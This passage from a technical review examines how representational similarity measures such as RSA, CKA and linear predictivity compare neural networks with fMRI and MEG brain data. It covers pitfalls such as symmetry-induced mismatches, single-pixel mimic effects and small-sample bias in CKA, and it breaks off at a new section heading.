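Sets of 62 or 92 isolated objects leave out most of what people see. Much recent work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) divides the cortex into 360 regions and computes an RDM for each region in each person. It compares these RDMs between people and with the RDMs of 37 vision and language models,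 giving the language models captions instead of the photographs.

Brain regions whose RDMs agreed more between people also agreed more with the vision models. A power law relating the two kinds of agreement across regions had an R² of 0.94. Differences in data quality would produce some of this relationship by themselves, because regions with more reliable signals had higher agreement between people, and noise also lowers agreement with models.

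In a region at the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement, the language models matched brain activity better than the vision models did. But their RSA scores were near zero or negative in early visual cortex and in scene-selective areas on the underside of the brain.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) used both regression and RSA to compare captions with fMRI responses for 906 of these photographs. With regression, captions significantly predicted responses in at least 90 per cent of voxels in face-, body- and place-selective areas, and the best captions did almost as well as features from vision models. With RSA, every set of captions significantly matched the face and body areas, but they matched the place areas less consistently. This suggests that captions can predict a region's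 responses even when the similarities between scenes differ between the captions and the region.

The type of language model matters too. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models trained to judge whether texts are similar in meaning matched the brain better than models trained to predict the next word. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used next-word models, and give this as a reason why other researchers found a match in brain areas where their own study did not.

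Some conclusions hold even when the method of comparison changes. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) tested networks based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its own input and correcting the errors. They used reweighted RSA on 515 photographs that all participants had seen to compare their main network with two standard image classifiers in seven visual regions. The main network matched the brain significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The results were similar when they used the best single layer without reweighting.

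### Rankings change with the measure

Other conclusions depend on the measure. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that different measures rank the same models inconsistently. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues cite this result in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026). They tested 47 vision models against fMRI responses from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos, and scored every model by both linear predictivity and RSA.

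The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video without labels, scored highest overall on both linear predictivity and RSA. The best models' linear predictivity matched or exceeded the average agreement between two people's brains in almost every region, which leaves little room to identify a better model with that measure, but their RSA scores did not saturate in this way.

Part of the saturation arises because models are compared with how well one person's fMRI data predict another's. Those data are noisy, while a model's features contain no measurement noise. When Höfling and colleagues instead predicted each person's data from the average of the other nine people's, the standard was substantially higher, and they consider it a more meaningful target.

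Even with RSA, several quite different models were statistically equivalent to the best one in most regions. To separate them, Höfling and colleagues used each region's profile of similarity to all the other regions. For example, V1 in one person resembles V2 in another more than it resembles a high-level area. These profiles were stable across people, so a good model of V1 should have the same profile as V1. Every model matched the profiles less well than other people's brains did, and the V-JEPA models, despite their high RSA scores, did poorly in most regions. They resembled many regions at once, whereas a real region resembles some much more than others.

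Comparisons across separate studies are harder to interpret. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) contrasts two sets of findings. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their match to brain and behavioural data, more accurate image classifiers scored higher until the trend levelled off. A study that used RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. The two used different models and data as well as different measures, so the choice of measure may not explain the conflicting results. Using a common collection of benchmarks, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* that models' neural and behavioural scores had low and sometimes negative correlations with each other. This suggests that "brain-like" should not be treated as a single quality,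 but the study did not test RSA against regression.

Some rankings also change by chance. A difference between two models may not recur with new people or new images, so researchers often estimate the uncertainty by resampling both. Schütt and colleagues found that the simple version of this procedure counts measurement noise three times. If people, images and noise each contribute a variance of 1, the true total is 3, but the procedure gives 5. Resampling only people gives 2, and so does resampling only images. The corrected estimate doubles the sum of these two results and subtracts the result of resampling both, which gives 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3. The uncorrected version overestimates the uncertainty, so it can miss real differences between models.

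Some comparisons between networks and brains give the same result under different measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) reports that the directions that recur across many artificial networks are also the most similar to human visual cortex. The pattern held under ridge regression, unregularised regression and one-to-one matching that allowed no reweighting. A result that holds under both loose and strict measures is much more reliable than one that holds under only one kind.

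### What would settle the choice

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. This sets a sensible passing threshold for any similarity measure, but it doesn't identify the right measure, because almost every model would pass if the measure were loose enough.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) look for the strictest set of transformations that still maps responses accurately from one animal to another, then allow only those transformations when comparing models with brains. Measurement could then settle much of the dispute about invariance. If rotations related the same area in two animals as accurately as general linear maps did, ordinary RDMs would be strict enough and reweighting would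 allow too much. If accurate maps had to include stretches, researchers using ordinary RDMs would reject good models. If reordering the neurons were enough, researchers should use measures that don't ignore rotations.

The best data for this question would be recordings of many neurons from the same area in several animals, with enough of the same images shown to each animal to fit the looser maps without overfitting. With fMRI, the question can be answered only for voxels. Even if two people's neurons matched one to one, their voxels would divide the cortex differently, so relating the voxels would take a looser map. The right measure for fMRI may therefore be looser than the right one for neurons.

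A measure has to separate brain areas that are known to differ, as well as find agreement between individuals. A map flexible enough to predict V1 equally well from another animal's V1 and from its IT would relate individuals very accurately without showing what makes V1 different. The profiles of Höfling and colleagues test for this separation.

The similarity function used to fill the matrix needs a separate test. *Measures of Neural Similarity* judges candidate functions by how well they predict which stimuli a decoder confuses when given the brain data. Within a study, the candidates ranked in much the same order across brain regions. But the researchers chose the decoder, and it may use information that the brain does not use. The animal's own mistakes would be a more independent standard, because they depend on the information its later brain areas use.

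## Networks with the same function can have different matrices

Advocates of looser and stricter measures disagree first over what a difference between two RSMs means. Stretching a representation changes its RSM, but the next layer can undo the stretch, so two networks can have different RSMs and still compute the same function. Such cases are easy to construct, and some arise in ordinary training, so researchers can't take a mismatch alone as a sign that two networks work differently.

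Strictly, two networks have the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. Some experiments use a weaker standard, the same accuracy on a test set. Two individual layers are usually said to have the same function if a suitable readout could do equally well from either set of responses.

### Four neurons on a ring

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use a network whose stimuli are directions, each given by an angle θ. Four neurons have preferred angles of φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. A neuron with preferred angle θᵢ responds with ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ)), which is 1 at the preferred angle and falls to 0 at 90° from it. Changing the offset φ shifts all four preferred angles by the same amount.

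For any φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the responses to four evenly spaced stimuli are:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

Every response has length 1, and the responses to opposite stimuli have a dot product of 0. For neighbouring stimuli, the dot product is sin φ cos φ. When φ is 0, this is 0, so all four responses are equally far apart and the matrix shows no ring. When φ is 45 degrees, it is 0.5, so the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites.

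Decoding is perfect at every offset. Multiplying each neuron's response by an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction, then adding the four arrows, recovers the stimulus. Neurons 1 and 3 have opposite preferred directions. Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for any number a, their arrows add up to the stimulus's component along that axis. Neurons 2 and 4 supply the component along the perpendicular axis. If φ changes, the readout only has to turn by the same angle.

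The measured difference depends on the similarity measure and the stimuli. For these four stimuli, CKA between offsets of 0 and 45 degrees is 0.82, the lowest value that any two offsets can produce. The Pearson correlation between the RDMs is undefined if either offset is 0, because all distances are then equal. It is exactly 1 between any two offsets strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, because only the distance between neighbours changes. With eight evenly spaced stimuli, the Pearson correlation between offsets of 0 and 45 degrees is 0.66. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

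### Turning the stimuli is not the same as rotating response space

Turning the neurons by φ has the same effect as turning every stimulus by φ in the opposite direction. If h(θ) is the list of responses at an offset of 0, the turned network responds with h(θ − φ). As θ goes round the circle, the responses of both networks trace the same closed curve in response space, but each stimulus falls at a different point on it. Rotating response space instead moves the whole curve rigidly, so each stimulus keeps its place on the curve.

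The RSM stays the same only if the two operations coincide, which means that a single orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

h(θ − φ) = h(θ)Q

for every θ. (This follows from the theorem that equal RSMs imply an orthogonal map.) Without the ReLU, the condition would always hold. The dot product between the responses to θ and θ′ would be 2cos(θ − θ′), which doesn't contain φ. With the ReLU, it holds only for turns by multiples of 90 degrees, which merely reorder the neurons. Engineers can build networks, called equivariant networks, that satisfy such a condition by design, but most architectures do not guarantee it.

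Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the turned networks are equivalent in a much stronger sense than both allowing perfect decoding. Suppose that all directions are equally common, and that turning the stimulus either turns the correct answer by the same angle or leaves it unchanged. One network then makes the same errors at θ that the other makes at θ + φ, so their average errors over the circle are equal. The proof also covers noisy neurons, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the noiseless response. Fixed Gaussian noise and Poisson noise, a standard model of spike counts, both meet this condition.

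This is consistent with Kriegeskorte and Wei, who showed that under even Gaussian noise the distances determine how well a linear decoder can distinguish any set of stimuli. At an offset of 0, the squared distance is 2 between the stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees and 1 between those at 45 and 135 degrees. At an offset of 45 degrees, the two values swap. Noise therefore makes a different pair harder to tell apart in each network, while performance over the whole ring stays the same. The RSMs reflect this difference between pairs, but it does not mean that one network encodes direction better than the other.

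The equivalence fails when the task breaks the symmetry. If an animal needs to judge whether things are upright, some directions matter more than others, and the offset affects how well it does. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also don't consider sensitivity to φ a fault in every study. A researcher may want to know whether each of the four stimuli activates one neuron, as at an offset of 0, or two equally, as at 45 degrees.

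### When the offset stops mattering

Adding neurons makes the effect shrink quickly. If the number of neurons n is a multiple of 4 and each neuron responds over half the circle, the cosine between neighbouring stimuli varies with φ over a range of

(2/n) tan(π/n)

with the angle in radians. The range is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. But it depends on how many neurons respond to each stimulus, so narrower tuning brings the effect back. What matters is roughly the number of neurons multiplied by their tuning width. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also expect the number of neurons needed to suppress the effect to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the stimuli vary.

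Training can also leave a large layer with few effective neurons. In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 15 neurons learned to reproduce their two-dimensional input. When the networks learned from one example at a time, which makes the updates noisy, the 15 neurons clustered around four preferred directions. With batches of 100 examples, their preferred directions stayed spread out. Adding a penalty on total activity, to imitate the energy that firing uses, silenced all but four neurons even with the larger batches.

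To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Each autoencoder had 32 hidden neurons, many of which came to respond to a limited range of angles. Together, these neurons covered the circle roughly evenly. The researchers had not set an offset, so they estimated it from the neurons' preferred angles.

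Among the runs that ended with 15 active neurons, CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their offsets grew. The correlation was −0.91 for cosine RSMs and −0.56 for dot-product RSMs, where differences in response strength add variation. These correlations measure how consistently CKA fell, not how far. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the offset (r = 0.03). More importantly, independently trained networks ended up with different offsets and performed equally well.

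The evidence from standard image models is weaker. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that CKA changed for ResNet-18 and two newer networks when each image was paired with a rotated copy. But these networks were trained on photographs, which mostly have a right way up, so their responses to rotated images are probably not equivalent in the sense of the proof. The researchers offer the result only as evidence that such networks' RSMs can change when the stimuli are rotated.

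### Matrices that drift during training

A network can keep changing after it has learned its task, because each update includes some randomness and many sets of weights work equally well. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in brains representational drift. In earlier models, this drift came from symmetries in the network, such as rotations of the responses that the next layer compensates for. Changes of this kind leave the RSM stable.

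The ring shows that the RSM can drift too. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth continued to train small autoencoders, the preferred angles kept turning together, and the off-diagonal entries rose and fell without settling. With three-dimensional inputs, the changing entries formed three groups that moved separately, as the theory predicted. With ten-dimensional inputs, they formed 45. Recordings from the cortex also show RSMs changing over time. On this account, such changes alone do not show that the animal has learned or forgotten anything.

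### Four classes of linear solution

The ring involves one kind of change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every change to the weights that preserves the function of a simpler network, with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. If S holds the inputs, with one row per stimulus, the hidden responses are SW₁ and the outputs are SW₁W₂. For given inputs, the hidden layer's RSM depends only on W₁, while the output depends on the product W₁W₂, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

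They call any weights that reach the lowest possible training error a general linear solution, and define three special classes within this set:

| Class | What the weights also minimise | RSM on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing further | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares solution | ‖W₁W₂‖², the size of the whole input–output map | Almost unrestricted |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | ‖SW₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden responses plus that of the readout weights | Unique |
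| Minimum weight-norm solution | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total size of the weights | Unique |

A least-squares solution ignores input directions that never occurred in training. This affects its output for new inputs but doesn't further limit the hidden responses to the training inputs, so its RSM can vary as much as that of any general solution. The hidden layer only has to keep the information needed to produce the output. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to place items in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the hidden responses, plotted as points, outlined an elephant, and the network still performed the task perfectly.

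A network that has to reproduce its input is the easiest place to see why the other two classes have a unique RSM. Suppose the inputs A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network has two hidden neurons. If both weight matrices are the identity, the hidden responses are those of Network X, with squared distances AB, AC and BC of 2, 1 and 1. Doubling neuron 1's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged but changes the squared distances to 5, 1 and 4. Both networks are least-squares solutions.

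Only the first network is a minimum weight-norm solution. The squared weights sum to 4 in the first network and to 6.25 in the second. In general, if W₁ stretches a direction by a factor s, W₂ must shrink it by the same factor, and together they add s² + 1/s² to the sum of squared weights. This is smallest when s is 1, so W₁ can't stretch any direction in a minimum weight-norm solution. It can still rotate or reflect the responses, but that doesn't change the RSM.

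Minimising the hidden responses instead of the incoming weights gives a different RSM. The three inputs vary most along the diagonal through (1, 1), so minimising the responses shrinks that direction, and the squared distances become 2, 0.79 and 0.79. For a given task, all networks with the smallest incoming weights therefore share one RSM, as do all networks with the smallest hidden responses, but the two RSMs usually differ. They are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

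Braun and colleagues simulated networks whose weights changed at random while their output stayed the same. The RSA correlation between two least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably. It stayed at 1 between two solutions of the same minimum-norm class, and was constant but lower between a least-squares solution and a minimum-norm one. Linear predictivity did not solve the problem. It was worst when they predicted a least-squares solution from a minimum-norm solution of the same function, because the least-squares solution's hidden layer also carried input information that the task didn't need.

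A nonlinear network has similar freedom, although nobody has a complete description of its solutions. In a ReLU network, one can add neurons with no outgoing weights, copy a neuron and halve both copies' outgoing weights, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes preserve the output exactly but can alter the RSM almost arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues used them to remove the visible class structure from the RSM of a network trained on handwritten digits.

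### Changing CKA and keeping the classification

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, look for changes that affect CKA strongly and classification hardly at all. Their main example moves some of the responses a distance c in one direction and leaves the rest where they were. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and altered responses approaches

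(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖²/v) · √D

where ρ is the share of responses that stayed put, m is the average of those responses, v is the average squared length of all the original responses, and D measures how many dimensions the originals effectively occupy. The formula assumes centred responses. The large shift creates one direction with enormous variance, which dominates the centred RSM, and the formula gives the share of that pattern in the original.

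The theorem holds even when only one response differs between the two sets. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, CKA tends to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 responses are identical.

Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the responses in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then moved a subset of the responses in a direction that didn't cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered responses fell to nearly 0, although a linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the response to a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much further. In a test on artificial data, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel did not detect such a shift, but Kornblith and colleagues had found that kernel width less informative.

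They then retrained whole networks to keep their old outputs while each network's CKA map, the table of similarities between its layers, approached a target they chose. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent in the original network, 85.5 per cent when linear CKA between all layers was pushed as high as possible, and 85.4 per cent when it was pushed as low as possible. They could also make the map resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. In one altered network, a group of images from a single class had moved far from all the others. This shift was not an explicit training target, and it is the kind that the theorem describes.

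Such changes can occur naturally, although Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. Wide and deep networks often have large blocks of layers with very similar RSMs, and Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that a few dominant images caused this pattern. Davari and colleagues removed this pattern from three wide networks, and accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less. CKA had detected a real feature of those networks, but that feature came from a handful of images and had little effect on how well the networks classified the rest.

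Model stitching tests function more directly. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection and measures how well the hybrid performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares this test with CKA on two image datasets. One version of the test also used altered images that the first network responds to as it does to the originals, and its functional score could differ considerably from CKA.

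### Features that matter equally but vary unequally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report a more systematic source of mismatches than the deliberate or random changes described so far. They trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros to answer two unrelated questions. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network answered both perfectly on new lists, using a linear readout from the same hidden layer.

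The easy answer took up over 50 per cent of that layer's variance, and the hard one about 5 per cent. CKA weights patterns by their variance, so the easy answer counts for much more. If we take the ratio as ten to one and ignore the rest of the variance, this network's CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy answer and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard answer. In Lampinen and colleagues' own comparisons, which used RSA, pairs of networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

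Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy answer first, and teaching it the hard one first narrows the gap without closing it. The rest arises because a hard feature has more than one natural representation. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is a small example. A network can compute it with one neuron for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Or it can use one neuron for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and add them:

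| Inputs | At least one, both | Only first, only second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The outputs are identical, but the Pearson correlation between the two RDMs is −1, and CKA is 0.2. The first network gives the same response to (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second gives the same response to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no map, linear or nonlinear, can turn either set of responses into the other, and the networks would still not match under a measure that ignored more transformations.

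The preference for easy features is common but not universal. Image networks without residual connections gave most variance to an object's colour, which they learned first. At least for pictures of single objects, networks with residual connections favoured shape, which they learned last. So one can't correct an RSM just by assuming that the hard features are too weak.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, consider whether "bias" is the right word, since the differences in variance reflect real differences in how networks compute the features. They keep the word because researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance will draw biased conclusions. They also doubt that a new measure would help much. A measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal, and in the small network all but two dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect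 on the output.

The noise ceiling in brain studies has the same problem, because it counts real differences between people as noise. If two people compute something in incompatible ways, as the two exclusive-or networks do, a model could reach the ceiling and still miss part of what both brains compute. Lampinen and colleagues think this is possible, but they experimented on artificial networks, and it isn't known whether brains also give simple features more variance.

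### What the geometry can still affect

Defenders of RSMs can reply that identical output is too narrow a standard for comparing networks. Two networks with the same outputs may respond differently to damage or further training, and differences in their representational geometry may explain why.

Their best support comes from Braun and colleagues, who asked what would lead a linear network to adopt a solution with a unique RSM. They found that noise in the weights does, because an error in W₂ changes the output more when the hidden responses are large, and an error in W₁ changes it more when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with ‖SW₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², which a minimum representation-norm solution minimises. Noise in the hidden neurons has a similar effect if activity is penalised, since small readout weights limit the noise and the penalty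 limits the responses. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because it passes through the whole map W₁W₂ and only the product affects the error.

Such solutions would suit brains, because synapses are unreliable and firing takes energy. Training often favours them in artificial networks too, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes a network towards the minimum weight-norm class. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks, where versions with rescaled, copied or unread neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed their weights. Copying did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

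Geometry also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that already represented an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on it to predict labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features predicted the label strongly, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Classifiers trained on a second network with the same outputs but a stronger hard feature would presumably have learned something different. This is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues, who argue that gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance.

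The reply is only partly right about generalisation. Two networks that give the same output for every input generalise identically, even if their RSMs differ. Braun and colleagues also prove that a linear network can minimise its error on a second dataset and still have an almost unrestricted RSM on the first. Geometry affects how a new readout generalises, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, but it need not affect the network's own performance on new data.

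The reply also doesn't apply to the ring. Rotating the preferred angles doesn't change performance under noise, and if the stimuli are evenly spaced around the circle, a penalty on activity doesn't favour any offset. The exception is when there are only four stimuli, because an offset of 0 then needs the least activity. Researchers also can't remove the effect by subtracting the similarity of the inputs from the RSM, as Cui and colleagues proposed for a different problem, because the amount subtracted is the same at every offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest comparing networks with a measure that ignores the symmetry, but researchers generally have to know what the symmetry is to build one.

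## Different systems can have matching matrices

Like a low score, a high score can mislead. It means that responses to the probe stimuli are arranged similarly in both systems, but the systems may be responding to different features of the stimuli. The score may also be inaccurate, because researchers calculate it from a limited number of stimuli and, in brains, from a small share of the neurons.

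### Features that vary together

Suppose one system responds only to whether an object is glossy, and another only to whether it is round. A researcher shows both systems balloons, light bulbs and dogs. The balloons and bulbs are glossy and round, and the dogs are neither, so each system has one response for balloons and bulbs and another for dogs. The two RDMs match perfectly, although neither system detects the property that the other uses.

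Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. Their simplest demonstration applies the same two similarity functions, an RBF kernel and the cosine, to two sets of stimuli. Each set consists of points in a plane that form two clusters of 50. When the clusters lie around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points from different clusters are far apart and in different directions from the origin, so the two similarity matrices are highly correlated. When the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), their centres are as far apart as before but in the same direction, and the correlation is low.

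### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in image classifiers. One network learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Other copies of it learned from photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the class, so it was in one place for every ship and another for every cat. These copies came to rely on the pixel alone. They classified new images perfectly when it was present and did no better than guessing when it was missing.

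In one condition, the researchers searched for ten pixel positions whose pairwise distances had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the distances between the ten classes in the ordinary network. In two other conditions, the pixel distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances.

They repeated the experiment with brain recordings in place of the ordinary network. For monkey IT, they used 3,200 images in eight categories and a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, again choosing positions to fit the brain's RDM. For human IT, they used the 92 photographs from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans, and put the pixels for related categories close together without using the brain's RDM to choose the positions. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the image and those for animate ones near the bottom, with faces closer to other faces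 than to bodies.

| Compared with | Position of the pixel or patch | RSA score when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Fitted to the network's RDM | About as high as between two ordinary networks |
| Ordinary network | Unrelated or opposite | Much lower |
| Monkey IT | Fitted to the brain's RDM | As high as for a network trained on ordinary photographs |
| Monkey IT | Unrelated or opposite | Significantly lower |
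| Human IT | Related categories close together | As high as for a network trained on ordinary photographs |
| Human IT | Random | Significantly lower |

The experiments with fitted positions show only that such a match is possible, since the researchers built it in. The monkeys had also seen the images without patches, so the two systems did not receive the same stimuli. The human experiment is more worrying because it needed only a rough hierarchy of categories, and natural features may well follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape, and they differ from ships in all three.

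From this, Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaking a high score for a shared mechanism is "not just possible but also probable". This claim goes further than their evidence, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot tell whether such a confound explains any published result. Their networks would also probably fail a finer test that correlates the dissimilarities within categories, as the 2008 study did, because a network that relies only on the pixel is unlikely to distinguish two pictures of the same category.

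A looser measure, such as linear regression, would not solve the problem. If two dot-product RSMs are equal, a rotation or reflection turns one set of responses into the other, so a regression fitted to those stimuli would also succeed. The score itself is correct, since the geometry is the same. Someone who thinks that a representation consists only of the relations among responses could accept that the pixel network and the brain represent these images alike, but would also have to accept that they stop doing so when the pixel moves.

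### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Some of the agreement between networks does not depend on learning. A wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so images with similar pixels get similar responses in the early layers of almost any network. Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two networks that they had randomised by adding heavy noise to every weight. Linear CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

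Their correction subtracts the part of each RSM that the inputs' own similarities can account for. Let K⁰ be the similarity matrix of the raw inputs. The corrected matrix is

K − αK⁰, with α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

where α is the regression coefficient that makes the remainder as small as possible. The researcher corrects both networks' matrices in this way and then compares the remainders. The method works on RDMs too. Suppose three inputs have squared distances of (2, 2, 1), and two networks turn these into (5, 3, 2) and (3, 5, 2). The Spearman correlation between the networks is 0.5. For both, α is 2, and subtracting (4, 4, 2) leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose correlation is −1. All the apparent agreement came from the inputs.

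CKA needs an extra step because the remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which no set of responses could produce. Cui and colleagues drop those eigenvalues and rescale the rest. Rotations, reflections and overall scaling still don't change the corrected scores.

The correction reduced CKA to 0.43 for the randomised networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which is the expected order. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, and counted how many of these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all of them did with corrected CKA, compared with none or 28 per cent with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, no more than 4 per cent did with either version.

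The correction's other benefits varied a lot. When Cui and colleagues trained a multilingual language model further on one of four languages, the corrected similarity to the original model had a rank correlation of 0.92 with that language's closeness to English, compared with −0.36 for ordinary CKA. When they used similarity between image classifiers to predict similarity in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

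The method assumes that the inputs' similarities add to the network's. This is less plausible in deep layers, which come after many nonlinear steps. Subtracting the previous layer's RSM instead of the inputs' helps there, but it discards what the layer inherited from all the earlier ones. The correction also removes some real agreement. Two random networks that both preserve the distances between images do have similar representations, and the similarity is spurious only as evidence of what they learned in training. K⁰ contains only similarity between whole images, so one added pixel barely changes it, and the correction would leave the pixel networks' match almost intact.

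### Too few stimuli raise the score

Even without any confound, CKA can be high for unrelated responses. Suppose two networks each produce 1,000 random numbers for each of 100 stimuli, all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every diagonal entry of an RSM is a sum of 1,000 squares, so it is close to 1,000. The other entries average 0, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The diagonal therefore accounts for about 91 per cent of the sum of squared entries, and it is nearly the same in both networks, so CKA is about 0.91.

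Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random responses that, when the number of stimuli n is large, amounts to

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of neurons.

| Stimuli | Neurons in each network | CKA for unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
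| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

Real neurons are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the baseline is usually lower than this. The baseline can still account for the whole score. For example, networks X and Y from the first section have a CKA of 0.77 on three stimuli. The six ways to pair X's stimuli with Y's give scores of 0.58, 0.77 and 0.97, twice each. Their average is 0.77, so the correct pairing scores no higher than a random one does on average.

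Murphy and colleagues recommend an estimator that Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their 2019 paper. It sets the diagonal of each RSM to zero and then centres the other entries with slightly different divisors. If aᵢⱼ is an entry, rᵢ the sum of row i and t the sum of the whole matrix, the new entry is

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and the diagonal stays at zero. The corrected CKA is the cosine similarity of the two resulting matrices. It is close to 0 for unrelated responses and can be negative. It needs at least four stimuli, because with three every entry comes out as 0, so Networks X and Y have no corrected score.

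To see how much this matters, Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. The recordings covered 720 images for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As controls, they shuffled the images in the brain data or replaced the data with random numbers. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for the real fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and for MEG there was no difference. Corrected CKA was slightly above zero for the real fMRI data, and zero for the real MEG data and both controls. Only the corrected scores showed early visual areas matching early layers and later areas matching later layers, as other studies had found.

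Uncorrected scores are especially misleading when brain areas differ in size. In these data, V1 had 997 voxels on average, and a face-responsive area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 images, the factor 1/√(1 + n/p) is 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. Even if random numbers replaced both areas' responses, V1 would score about twice as high as the face area when compared with any network layer.

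Language models have the same problem. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's responses raised uncorrected CKA. Noise spreads the variance over more dimensions, which makes the diagonal of the similarity matrix larger relative to the other entries.

### Too few neurons lower the score

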